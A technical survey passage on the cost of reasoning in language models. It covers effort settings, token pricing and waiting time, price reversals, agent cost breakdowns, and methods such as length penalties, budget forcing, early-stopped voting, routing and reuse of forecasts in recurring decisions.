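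Compared with always using the highest setting, the policy reduced the median model's cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, but it made four of the eight models more expensive, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88.3%.

The policy's success rate matched or exceeded that of the highest setting for every model and benchmark. This follows from how Sun and colleagues calculated it. They used runs they had already recorded and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it, which gave the policy two chances at each task instead of the fixed setting's one.

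A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task on DeepSWE:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
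| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, starting at low effort cut the cost by 37% and lowered the success rate by only three points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved almost nothing at low effort, starting there cut the cost by 28% but lowered the success rate by more than 13 points. Starting low therefore works best with a model that does fairly well at low effort.

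Like any form of retrying, it also needs a reliable check. In these tests, the benchmark's own grader determined whether the system retried. If the check accepts a wrong answer from the cheap attempt, the system returns that answer without retrying.

### Pricing the user's time

The bill for tokens leaves out the time that a person spends waiting. Sun and colleagues add it with the formula

full cost = token bill + w × N / (3,600 × r),

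where w is the value of an hour of the user's time, N is the number of tokens the model writes, and r is its speed in tokens per second. They set w to $33.54, the average hourly wage in the United States.

At 100 tokens per second, a model takes 100 seconds to write 10,000 tokens. That wait is worth 93 cents, while the tokens cost 10 cents at $10 per million. In the agent tests, waiting made up 58% to 98% of the full cost. For the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol always solved at extra high effort, about six minutes of waiting raised the average cost from $1.24 to $4.62.

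Including waiting time increased the saving from starting at low effort for most models. On Terminal-Bench, the saving rose from 4.8% to 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra but fell from 30.5% to 19.6% for Kimi K3.

The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while the model writes, which is realistic for a short question but not for an agent that runs for half an hour. On the other hand, it omits the time users wait for queues, prefill and tools.

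According to Franzen, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 40 dollars per million output tokens, and Fast mode doubles that. At the standard speed of about 103 tokens per second, 10,000 output tokens cost 40 cents and take 97 seconds. Fast mode adds 40 cents and saves up to 58 seconds. If it saves the full 58 seconds, it is worth the price when the user's time is worth more than about 25 dollars an hour. This ignores input tokens, which also cost more in Fast mode.

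### When the cheaper model costs more

A price list gives the cost per token but not the number of tokens a model will use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on 12 tasks, including some for agents. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost over all tasks was 38% higher.

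An earlier version of the study, with nine tasks and no agents, found such reversals in 21.8% of comparisons. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved an AIME problem about a lottery in much the same way, with visible answers of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost about two and a half times as much, even though its output tokens were priced at 3 dollars per million and GPT-5.2's at 14.

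To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per task, among 28 pairs of models, fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In the newer version, they also attribute much of the difference in cost to the number of turns agents take, which varied up to tenfold between models on the same query.

In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of general knowledge despite its lower list price, but Haiku ran without extended reasoning, which makes the comparison less informative. Gemini cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason, on the same test. Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one setting and did not include accuracy in their cost comparisons, so the model that cost less may have given worse answers.

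### The same request, a different bill

The same request can cost a different amount each time it is sent. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME problems six times to each of three models. On average, the longest reasoning for a problem had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest. The largest difference was 9.7-fold, for GPT-5 Mini, while Gemini 3 Flash never varied by more than about twofold. When a model varies this much, no method can predict the exact cost of a single request, although averages over many requests are more stable.

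Moon's main experiment shows how this variation complicates comparing settings. He sent 30 AIME problems to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to high and five times with no setting, which should be equivalent because high is the default. Calls averaged 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it, with accuracy of 92.7% and 91.3%. The cost difference was statistically significant, but the median costs were nearly identical, so a small number of expensive calls produced most of it. Moon also always sent the explicit request first, so changes in the service between calls could have affected the result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that setting effort to high explicitly makes a request more expensive.

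On one problem, a high-effort call that gave the right answer cost 39 cents, about 600 times as much as calls that gave a wrong one. A call can be cheap because the model did little reasoning.

A few requests can also account for much of the total cost. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems at an average of 21.6 cents per problem. Its median call cost about 10 cents, but one call cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total for all 30. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 at an average of 2.3 cents per problem. Compared with Terra, Fable cost about $2.89 more for each of its two additional correct answers.

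### Paying for hidden reasoning

Providers bill hidden reasoning as output, so users of a reasoning model may never see most of the tokens they pay for. In the lottery example, reasoning made up 95% of Gemini 3 Flash's billed output.

Sun and colleagues compare this to what economists call a *credence good*, a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed every new part. Similarly, a correct answer at high effort doesn't show whether low effort would have been enough. The user could rerun the request at a lower setting, but this costs more money, and one run would not settle the question because results vary.

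Users also have to trust the provider's count of hidden tokens. Moon recalculated his bills from the token counts that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, and the totals matched their billing pages to the cent. This confirms the arithmetic but not the number of hidden tokens the model generated. Since providers earn more when a model writes more, Sun and colleagues want them to make reasoning charges verifiable.

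### What makes up an agent's bill

For an agent, the bill depends on three prices: for output, for new input, and for input that the server already has in its cache. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, broke down the cost of 2,700 runs in which Kimi K3 repaired software:

| Type of token | Share of the bill |
|---|---|
| Output, including reasoning | 51.1% |
| New input | 13.4% |
| Cached input | 35.5% |

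Output made up 2.7% of all tokens but more than half of the cost. Smékal concludes that shortening the input would save little, since new input is a small part of the cost. However, a shorter history would also reduce the 35.5% of the cost spent on cached input, and taking fewer turns reduces spending on output, new input and cached input.

The shares of the cost that come from input and reasoning vary between models and price lists. In the DeepSWE runs that Sun and colleagues analysed, input accounted for 69% to 91% of the cost and reasoning for at most 15%. When input accounts for most of the cost, reasoning affects the bill mostly through the number of turns.

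Smékal tested a model on five repair tasks, each described in twelve ways, at three effort settings, and ran every combination 15 times. The typical cost per run rose almost fivefold, from about 12 cents at low effort to 56 cents at maximum. Four of the five tasks had overall success rates of at least 98%, so the model must have solved each of them at least 94% of the time even at low effort. Maximum effort could therefore raise the success rate on those tasks by at most six percentage points.

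Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user wanted also raised the cost, by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. Leaving out concrete examples of what the repaired program should do increased the number of turns by 20.1% at low effort, but by only 2.1% at maximum effort.

None of the descriptions made the cost more predictable. Repeated runs with the same description and setting typically differed from their average by a factor of about 1.3. Smékal also cites Bai and colleagues, who found differences of up to 30-fold between identical runs. Estimates of a new task's cost based only on other tasks had a median error of 161%. A single low-effort trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the median error to 36%.

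### Cost per task in late 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes an average cost per task for the tests in its Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index, introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Long agent tasks make up much of the index, so the average task costs far more than a typical chat.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November, at 65, and cost $26.54 per task at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis. During the test, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about a hundred to one. The output cost about $11,000. The input would have cost $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million tokens, or about $4,500 if the 98% cache discount applied to all of it. Without caching, such an agent would cost many times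 as much to run.

Slightly less capable models can cost much less. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Its token prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, so it must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. Most of the models on the Pareto frontier of score against cost were from OpenAI, with some from Anthropic and Meta.

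Lowering the effort setting is not always the best way to save money. The French trade publication LeMagIT judged Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort and less efficient at medium and low (*Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher*, 2026). A user who needs less reasoning may do better with a cheaper model.

Costs from different versions of the index are not comparable because the tasks changed. Artificial Analysis gives $1.67 per task in *GPT-6 Astra (max)* and $5.98 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, but the figures come from different versions, both older than version 5.

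Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill either. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, using an older version of the index. GPT-6 Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens, but its prices were 2.5 times as high, and each task cost 75% more. On a separate set of programming tasks, it used a third as many tokens, so it cost about the same despite the higher prices, and it scored two points higher.

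Fast mode is also harder to justify for long agent tasks than for a single answer. If it doubled the whole bill for Fable 5.2, it would add $26.54 to an average index task and cut the 44 minutes of writing by at most 26 minutes. That would be worthwhile only if the user would otherwise spend all of the saved time waiting and valued it at about $60 an hour or more.

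## Ways to get the same answer for less

A developer can avoid paying for unnecessary reasoning by using fewer tokens per call, making fewer calls per decision, or lowering the cost of each call.

### Training with a price on length

In the earlier example, a reward that ignored length favoured 5,000-token answers that were right 52% of the time over 500-token answers that were right 50% of the time. A length penalty can reverse this. The simplest one is linear:

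reward = correctness − k × tokens,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and k is the price of a token. Suppose k is 0.01 per thousand tokens. A correct answer of 500 tokens then earns 0.995, and a correct answer of 5,000 tokens earns 0.95. In the example, the average rewards become 0.495 for the short answers and 0.47 for the long ones, so training favours the short ones. On a harder question, the model might be right 10% of the time with 500 tokens and 60% with 5,000. The averages are then 0.095 and 0.55, and the long answers still win. At this price, 4,500 extra tokens are worth writing only if they raise accuracy by more than 4.5 percentage points.

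GRPO can distort the length penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of the two correct answers above, their advantages are +1 and −1, as if the long answer had been wrong. On questions the model always gets right, even a tiny penalty therefore strongly favours short answers. On questions it always gets wrong, the shortest wrong answer has the highest advantage, so the model learns to stop reasoning early. Developers can prevent the second problem by applying the penalty only to correct answers.

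Several models released in 2026 use a length penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a linear one, combined with an effort value that sets the budget for each rollout. Reinforcement learning improved the trade-off between score and length on DeepSWE, and the final model's score kept rising up to an effort value of 512, where it solved 41% of the tasks. Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* report that Inkling was trained with a similar per-token penalty and takes its effort level from a system message (an instruction placed before the user's prompt).

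*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lowers the penalty per token exponentially as the effort value rises. Suppose each step up in effort halves the penalty, and the benefit of one more token halves with every 1,000 tokens already written. Reasoning is worth continuing until the penalty for the next token exceeds its benefit, so each step up adds 1,000 tokens to the best length. DeepSeek also caps the total penalty. With a cap of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, an answer that has reached 10,000 tokens could keep growing without further penalty.

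Other training methods set a target length instead of penalizing every token. L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a target number of tokens in the prompt. L1-Exact lowers the reward for missing the target in either direction, so with a target of 1,000 tokens, correct answers of 600 and 1,400 tokens get the same reward. L1-Max treats the target as a maximum and gives the 600-token answer a higher reward. In both versions, the user has to guess how much reasoning a question needs. A developer can avoid this by setting the target to a fraction of the model's usual length for that question.

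Moonshot AI's training penalised Kimi K3 only for exceeding a problem's budget. *Kimi K3* (arxiviq) explains that the company trained specialised versions for general, agent and programming tasks at low, high and maximum effort, then combined them. The final model wrote its own answers, and the specialist for that kind of task and effort level supplied the reward. The model still used about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026). The count may reflect the effort setting more than the training, since Kimi (2026) launched the model with maximum effort as the default and added the lower levels later.

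A budget can also depend on which parts of the reasoning are useful. Zeng and colleagues used a tool called TokenProbe to select the most informative stretches of a chain of thought. They set the budget by multiplying the total length of these stretches by a factor that shrank during training. The average rollout of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from about 3,700 tokens to under 2,000.

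### Savings on easy and hard problems

The main objection to shorter reasoning is that hard problems may need the tokens that easy ones waste. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) tested this with a model of 7 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning to use fewer tokens:

| Benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school exercises) | 65% | 1.7 points |
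| MATH-500 | 37% | 2.2 points |
| AIME 2024 (contest problems) | 16% | 3.3 points |

The saving on GSM8K was four times the saving on AIME, and the accuracy loss was half as large. Someone who chose the method for its GSM8K result would save less than expected on contest problems. The AIME loss of 3.3 points is one problem out of 30 and could be chance. The difference in savings is clearer, and a sensible penalty on tokens should produce some of it, because training removes the most tokens where they help least.

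Zeng and colleagues saved 69% on mathematics and lost only 1.4 points, but that loss is an average over four benchmarks, and it could be larger on the hardest one.

### Enforced budgets and early exit

A program can limit reasoning even if the model hasn't learned to be brief. In *budget forcing*, when the model reaches the limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. The program can also lengthen reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) point out that budget forcing relies on models fine-tuned on long chains of thought, and that this fine-tuning makes small models wordy and less accurate. They added reinforcement learning on about 1,500 examples to make a model with 1.5 billion weights more concise.

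Cutting off the response without requesting an answer is much worse. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) tested hybrid models, in which a fixed-size memory replaces part of the KV cache. With a limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning and answer together, 78% to 100% of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished and counted as wrong. Such a tight limit also hides savings. An edit to the models' memory shortened reasoning on GSM8K by 10.4% when the limit was 34,000 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, no version of the edit changed the average length by more than 2.4%, because nearly every response reached the limit.

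*Early exit* adapts the stopping point to the question. At intervals, the program prompts the model for a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. Suppose a model would write 10,000 tokens but reaches its final answer after 4,000. Trial answers of 20 tokens after every 500 tokens would add only 160 tokens by then, and stopping there would save 6,000. The method fails when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected. In Wang and colleagues' tests of self-consistency, PaLM-540B assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong chains. A program that relied on such probabilities would stop some chains before the model corrected a mistake.

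### Suppressing "wait"

Long chains of thought contain many words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait". Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted an average of 106 such words per response in 6,023 responses from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights. They lowered the probability of eight words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "however" and "but", each time the model chose a token. On MATH-500, responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter at every level of difficulty, and accuracy stayed about the same.

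When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Suppressing the first "wait" may therefore prevent a series of checks.

They also found that wrong responses contained twice as many of these words as correct ones. This is weak evidence that the words do harm, since hard problems cause more hesitation and more errors. Their analysis of failures is more informative, because it shows that the share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37% when the words were suppressed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, however, so other errors must have replaced most of the ones avoided.

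The result comes from one small model that often got stuck in loops, and a larger model may benefit more from rechecking its work. Suppression also requires control over token probabilities, which users of closed models often lack. Ding and colleagues therefore built it into training. For each question, they generated some rollouts with the words blocked and some without, so that GRPO could compare them. This reduced token use by 6% to 20% and slightly improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

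### Stored reasoning skills

A model that has solved thousands of similar problems still works out each new one from the beginning. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a second model to condense each long solution from earlier attempts into a short card that listed when to use a method, what to do and what to avoid. They turned failed attempts into warnings. For each new problem, a search program found the most relevant card and added it to the prompt.

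With cards from 93,000 mathematics problems, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 used 1,411 output tokens per problem on a separate set from the same collection, compared with 3,453 without cards. Its accuracy was 94.9% with cards and 95.1% without. Cost fell by 53.8%, slightly less than the 59.1% reduction in output tokens, because the card adds input tokens. Part of the saving may not come from the cards, since the standard prompt also told the model to keep its reasoning concise.

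The savings shrank on other problems. Zhao and colleagues built a second library from 7,616 contest problems and tested it on 120 questions from outside competitions:

| Model | Change in output, same collection | Change in output, outside contests |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −59.1% | −4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −22.4% | −8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −18.5% | +8.6% |

The cause could be the new problems or the second library's much smaller size. A poorly matched card can evidently lead a model to a wrong answer. In a separate test on 500 problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.6% without cards, 85.2% with a library of 2,500 cards and 91.2% with the full 93,000.

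Zhao and colleagues also compared the cards with two prompts that only call for brevity: TALE, which gives the model a token budget, and Chain of Draft, which tells it to write minimal notes. Both prompts lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on problems where it normally wrote more than 10,000 reasoning tokens. With cards, its accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 45% to 80%, and it used about half as many tokens.

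The way the hard problems were chosen probably inflates that gain. They were the ones on which the ordinary run had been longest, which includes runs that happened to go badly, so a simple rerun would probably have been shorter and more accurate too. The same bias should have helped TALE and Chain of Draft, yet both did worse, which is good evidence that forcing a model to be brief hurts its performance on hard problems.

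### Stopping a vote once it is decided

A majority vote is often decided before the last sample arrives. In a vote among five answers to a yes-or-no question, three matching answers settle the result, so the system can draw answers one at a time and stop at the third match. A model that is right 90% of the time then needs 3.3 calls on average instead of 5, and one that is right 60% of the time needs 4.1. Stopping early always gives the same result as counting all five votes, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

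Exact stopping saves at most about half of the calls. In a vote among 40 answers, even unanimous answers don't settle the result until the 21st. A system could stop sooner, for example when the first five agree, but it would sometimes return an answer that the full vote would have rejected. This is most likely when the model is strongly biased toward a wrong answer.

Drawing answers one at a time also means the calls can't run in parallel. A compromise is to draw three of the five together and the other two only if the first three disagree. The model that is right 90% of the time then needs 3.5 calls on average, in at most two rounds.

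### Extra calls for disputed actions

A web agent chooses an action at every step, such as clicking a button, and many of these choices are obvious. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b propose five actions at each step. Their method, CATTS, makes another call only when the vote is close, to an "arbiter" that compares the proposals and picks one. One version measures closeness by the difference in vote share between the two most popular actions. If four proposals agree, the margin is 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6, and the agent takes that action without calling the arbiter. If the votes split 2–2–1, the margin is 0 and the arbiter chooses.

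They tested it on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite and 300 from Online-Mind2Web, where tasks take more steps. Tokens include both input and output:

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 38.8%, 96,000 tokens | 22.6%, 169,000 tokens |
| Vote among five | 42.4%, 460,000 | 20.2%, 888,000 |
| Five proposals, arbiter at every step | 42.8%, 442,000 | 27.4%, 960,000 |
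| CATTS, best setting | 47.9%, 405,000 | 32.0%, 922,000 |

The arbiter ran on only about 40% to 60% of steps, and skipping it on the rest also improved the results. When it ran, it sometimes overruled the proposals even though nearly all of them agreed. The success rate was 35.0% on tasks where this happened and 46.9% on the others, although harder tasks may also give the arbiter more chances to overrule.

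The figures for CATTS are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Averaged over all thresholds, CATTS solved 45.6% of the WebArena-Lite tasks. It still used over four times as many tokens as drawing a single proposal per step, because it always drew five. Most of these were input tokens, and prompt caching would make the repeated ones much cheaper. Stopping the vote after three matching proposals would also reduce the number of tokens used.

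### Tree search that watches its budget

LATS chooses where to search next without considering how much budget remains, so it may still be exploring new branches when the budget runs out. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, made the choice depend on what is left. After every tool call, the model rates how much progress the step made, which gives each state s a value V(s). The search then picks the next state to extend with probability proportional to

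V(s)^(1/r),

where r is the remaining share of the tool calls or of the output tokens, whichever is smaller. Take two states with values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, r is 1 and the search picks the better state 67% of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the figure rises to 94%. If the budget is nearly gone and there is still no answer, the model has to give one from the most promising state.

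Li and colleagues compared the tree search with majority voting on four sets of questions that need facts from several documents. With 5 tool calls and 2,000 output tokens per question, gpt-oss-20b answered 33.8% correctly using the tree search and 19.4% using voting. Voting needed 20 calls and 8,000 tokens per question to reach 33.4%.

The ratings and the budget rule both raised the score. At a middle budget, voting scored 26.8%, and a tree search that picked states at random scored only 21.5%, because it spread its few calls over too many branches. Using the ratings to pick states raised the tree search's score to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%.

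The fourfold saving covers only tool calls and output tokens. Every step also needs a call to propose an action and a judgement of the result, and both take the history as input, so the saving in energy or money could be much smaller. Some of the advantage at low budgets may also come from the forced final answer, since only finished attempts counted in the vote.

Li and colleagues also prove that the search reaches an answer with high probability if its budget is large enough. They assume that some path makes steady progress, and they don't prove that the answer is correct. If a path has four steps and the search picks the right state at least 10% of the time, guaranteeing a 95% chance of reaching an answer takes about 149 search steps, far more than the 5 to 20 tool calls in the tests.

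### Routing requests to smaller models

*Routing* sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If 60% of requests go to a model that costs a tenth as much, the average cost falls to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 of the original, plus the cost of the router. Recognising the easy requests is difficult. It is much like choosing an effort level, which models did poorly in the tests by Sun and colleagues. If answers can be checked reliably, a system can avoid this prediction by trying the small model first and moving to the large one only when the answer fails the check.

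Workflows with several steps tolerate routing errors better, because a later step can often correct an earlier one. *Aragog*, a system by Dai and colleagues, takes advantage of this tolerance. With three models and five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign models to steps. For each request, a trained router predicts which assignments would be as accurate as using the largest model for every step. A scheduler then chooses among them as the request moves through the workflow, based on which servers are free.

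Dai and colleagues tested Aragog on four workflows with open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Compared with systems that choose models only when a request arrives, Aragog raised maximum throughput by 43% to 76% and cut median latency at peak load by 33% to 71%. Its accuracy stayed within 2% of that achieved by using the largest model at every step.

Higher throughput lets the same hardware serve more requests, but it doesn't guarantee that each one uses less energy. The scheduler may choose a large idle model over a small busy one because the large one will answer sooner. Preparing the router also takes a lot of computation, because developers must run every assignment on every training example.

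### Reasoning in hidden states

When a model writes out a chain of thought, each step reduces its *hidden state*, a list of thousands of numbers, to a single token. Coconut, a 2024 method that Zhao and colleagues mention as an alternative to shorter text, skips this conversion and passes the hidden state directly to the next step. Each step can then carry more information than a token, so the reasoning may need fewer steps.

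Each step still reads all the active weights, so it takes about as much time and energy as generating a token, and the method saves only by taking fewer steps. It also makes reinforcement learning and voting harder to use, because both need varied attempts. Those come from sampling tokens at random, whereas a hidden state passed on directly is the same every time. Speculative decoding is harder too, because a draft model would have no tokens to propose. People also couldn't read the reasoning to find out why an answer was wrong.

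### Which savings add up

When methods reduce different factors, the fractions that remain multiply. If a system makes 20% fewer calls, writes 40% fewer tokens in each, and uses 8-bit weights that cut the energy per token by 27%, it needs 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.35 of the original energy. Adding the three percentages would give a saving of 87%, but the actual saving is 65%. None of the studies above measured such a combination, and the calculation holds only if no method changes the effect of another.

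On a busy server, shortening the reasoning can cut energy per answer by a larger factor than it cuts the number of tokens. In the earlier calculation for Qwen3-32B on a full H200, cutting the text in each request from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 also cut the energy per token to a fifth, because more requests fit in memory. With a fifth as many tokens, each using a fifth of the energy, energy per answer would fall about 25-fold. The real gain would be smaller, since few servers are always full.

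Savings from methods that remove the same tokens don't fully add up. If a length penalty has already taught a model to avoid pointless checks, word suppression or early exit has fewer of them to remove. Reducing one factor can also increase another. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve with or without reasoning, it made four times as many calls with reasoning switched off.

Routing can conflict with prompt caching, because one model can't use another's KV cache. At Kimi's published prices for K3, an agent's history of 80,000 tokens costs 2.4 cents to read from the cache and 24 cents as new input. If the agent switched to a model at a fifth of the price, the first read of that history would cost 4.8 cents, twice as much as staying with K3. Later reads would cost about half a cent each, so ignoring output costs, switching would save money overall only if the agent made at least three more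 calls.

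## Decisions that recur or have a deadline

A decision that costs half a cent is cheap if it is made once, but making it every minute costs about $2,600 a year. Systems that control devices, dispatch work, play games or talk to customers have to make decisions repeatedly, so their costs add up. Many also have deadlines, after which an answer may be worthless.

### The time available for each decision

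A language model can take part in every decision only if

calls in sequence × seconds per call < time between decisions.

If the calls take different times, the left side is their sum. With four one-second calls in sequence, a system that finishes each decision before starting the next can decide at most once every four seconds. Overlapping the decisions would produce answers more often, but each would still be based on information four seconds old. Where a late answer does harm, the designer should use the calls' p99 latency instead of their average.

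The condition rules out many kinds of control. If a sensor takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, a model that generates 100 tokens per second produces only two tokens between readings.

### A phone power manager

Decisions that come minutes apart leave far more time. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PowerLens*, describe a system that adjusts 18 settings of an Android phone, such as screen brightness and location accuracy, to suit what the user is doing. It decides when the user switches apps and, by default, every five minutes. Each decision takes four calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each call needs the result of the one before:

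| Call | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what the user is doing | 162 | 1.9 s |
| Choose new settings | 712 | 5.9 s |
| Check them against safety rules | 76 | 2.4 s |
| Write the commands | 174 | 2.0 s |
| Total | 1,124 | 12.2 s |

The 12.2 seconds fit easily into five minutes, but a user who opens a map for ten seconds will have closed it before the new settings take effect. Each decision costs half a cent, so about 80 decisions a day cost 40 cents, or $146 a year.

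Other models were slower. The eight that Feng and colleagues tested took between 12.2 and 70.6 seconds per decision with reasoning off. At 100 tokens per second, 2,000 reasoning tokens in each of the four calls would add another 80 seconds.

A version with a single model call saved 48.4% of battery energy relative to an unmodified phone, compared with 38.8% for the full system. It saved more partly by switching off things the user needed, such as GPS, and 12.5% of its actions broke a safety rule, compared with 0.6% for the full system. It also lacked a separate safety check and any memory of the user's preferences, so the number of calls isn't the only cause of the difference.

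The system uses 0.5% of the phone's battery capacity per day, but this figure excludes the energy used in the data centre. At the opening example's invented rates of 0.1 J per input token and 1 J per output token, one decision with 7,407 input and 1,124 output tokens uses about 0.5 Wh, and 80 decisions use 41 Wh. The phone's battery holds about 25 Wh, so a 38.8% saving is at most 10 Wh per charge. A user who charges once a day gets longer battery life, but total electricity use rises unless Gemini uses less than a quarter of the assumed energy.

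### Reusing forecasts in a dispatching system

A dispatcher in a workshop has to choose the next job for each free machine without knowing which jobs will arrive later. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4, only to forecast how many jobs will arrive in the first and second halves of the coming period. An ordinary program calculates everything else. At each decision, the program keeps up to six promising choices and simulates each one up to three steps ahead in up to eight possible futures.

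The simplest version requests a new forecast in every simulated future, which leads to the 7,191 calls per episode mentioned earlier. Two changes reduce this to 18. At the measured 0.84 seconds per call, with all calls in sequence, the totals are:

| When the system requests a forecast | Calls per episode | Time for the calls |
|---|---|---|
| In every simulated future | 7,191 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
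| At most once per decision | 393 | 5.5 minutes |
| Only when the old forecast no longer fits | 18 | 15 seconds |

The first change loses no information. All the simulated futures for one decision start from the same history, so they can share one forecast.

The second change is an approximation in which the program carries the forecast over to the next decision and subtracts the jobs that have arrived. If the model forecast ten jobs and four have arrived, the updated forecast is six more. The program requests a new forecast only when arrivals differ from the old one by more than a set threshold, or when the old one no longer reaches far enough ahead.

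The final version makes about one call for every 22 decisions, so the average delay is 0.04 seconds per decision. This average is misleading for deadlines, because a decision that triggers a new forecast is still delayed by 0.84 seconds. The program could avoid this delay by using the old forecast until the new one arrives.

The system's penalty for late jobs was 6% to 21% lower than that of the best of eight simple dispatching rules in workshops where each operation has a fixed machine, and 22% to 46% lower where the dispatcher can also choose the machine. The comparison of the three versions covers only the number of calls, so it doesn't show whether reusing old forecasts made the schedules worse. In a test with a changing arrival rate, adding the model's recent forecast errors to the prompt cut the penalty by 41% without any additional calls.

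### Calling models only for exceptions

A fast program can also handle the routine cases and call language models for the rest. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) did this to check for faults in a simulated underwater vehicle, with a reading every 20 milliseconds. A small neural network predicts each reading. If the prediction is off by more than a set limit, three language models vote on whether the fault is real. The full system judged the failure correctly in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the manoeuvre, compared with 0% to 45% for the neural network and limit alone.

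The filter has to be selective enough for the models to keep up. Kwon and colleagues initially set the limit so that about 5% of normal readings would exceed it. At 50 readings per second, this would produce 2.5 false alarms per second. If a vote took longer than 0.4 seconds, the system would fall behind unless it ran several votes in parallel.

### Turning judgments into code

An agent can make decisions without calling the model at all if it first writes its judgments as a program. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in the GLEE competition, which consists of three economic games. Players divide a sum of money, negotiate a price, or recommend and buy products of uncertain quality.

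Between games, GPT-5.5 read the game records, looked for poor decisions and revised the playing program's code. In one bargaining game, for example, the program rejected a 44% share in round one but accepted the same share in round seven. The next version accepted 43% or more in any round up to the sixth. Some revisions added small statistical models fitted to past games, such as one that estimates the chance that an opponent will accept an offer.

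After 725 revisions, the program ranked first in the competition and took an average of 0.12 to 0.20 milliseconds per decision, depending on the game. By September 2026 it had played 42,917 games. If these were as long as the games Fu and colleagues recorded in detail, they contained about 450,000 actions, and making a two-second model call for each action would have taken about 250 hours in total.

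Early versions could also call a language model, Grok 4.6, during a game. These calls took seconds and mostly failed. The model gave a valid answer for about one in eleven actions, and its answers matched the code's in all but one case. Later versions replaced these calls with fixed rules, so the final program doesn't call a language model during play.

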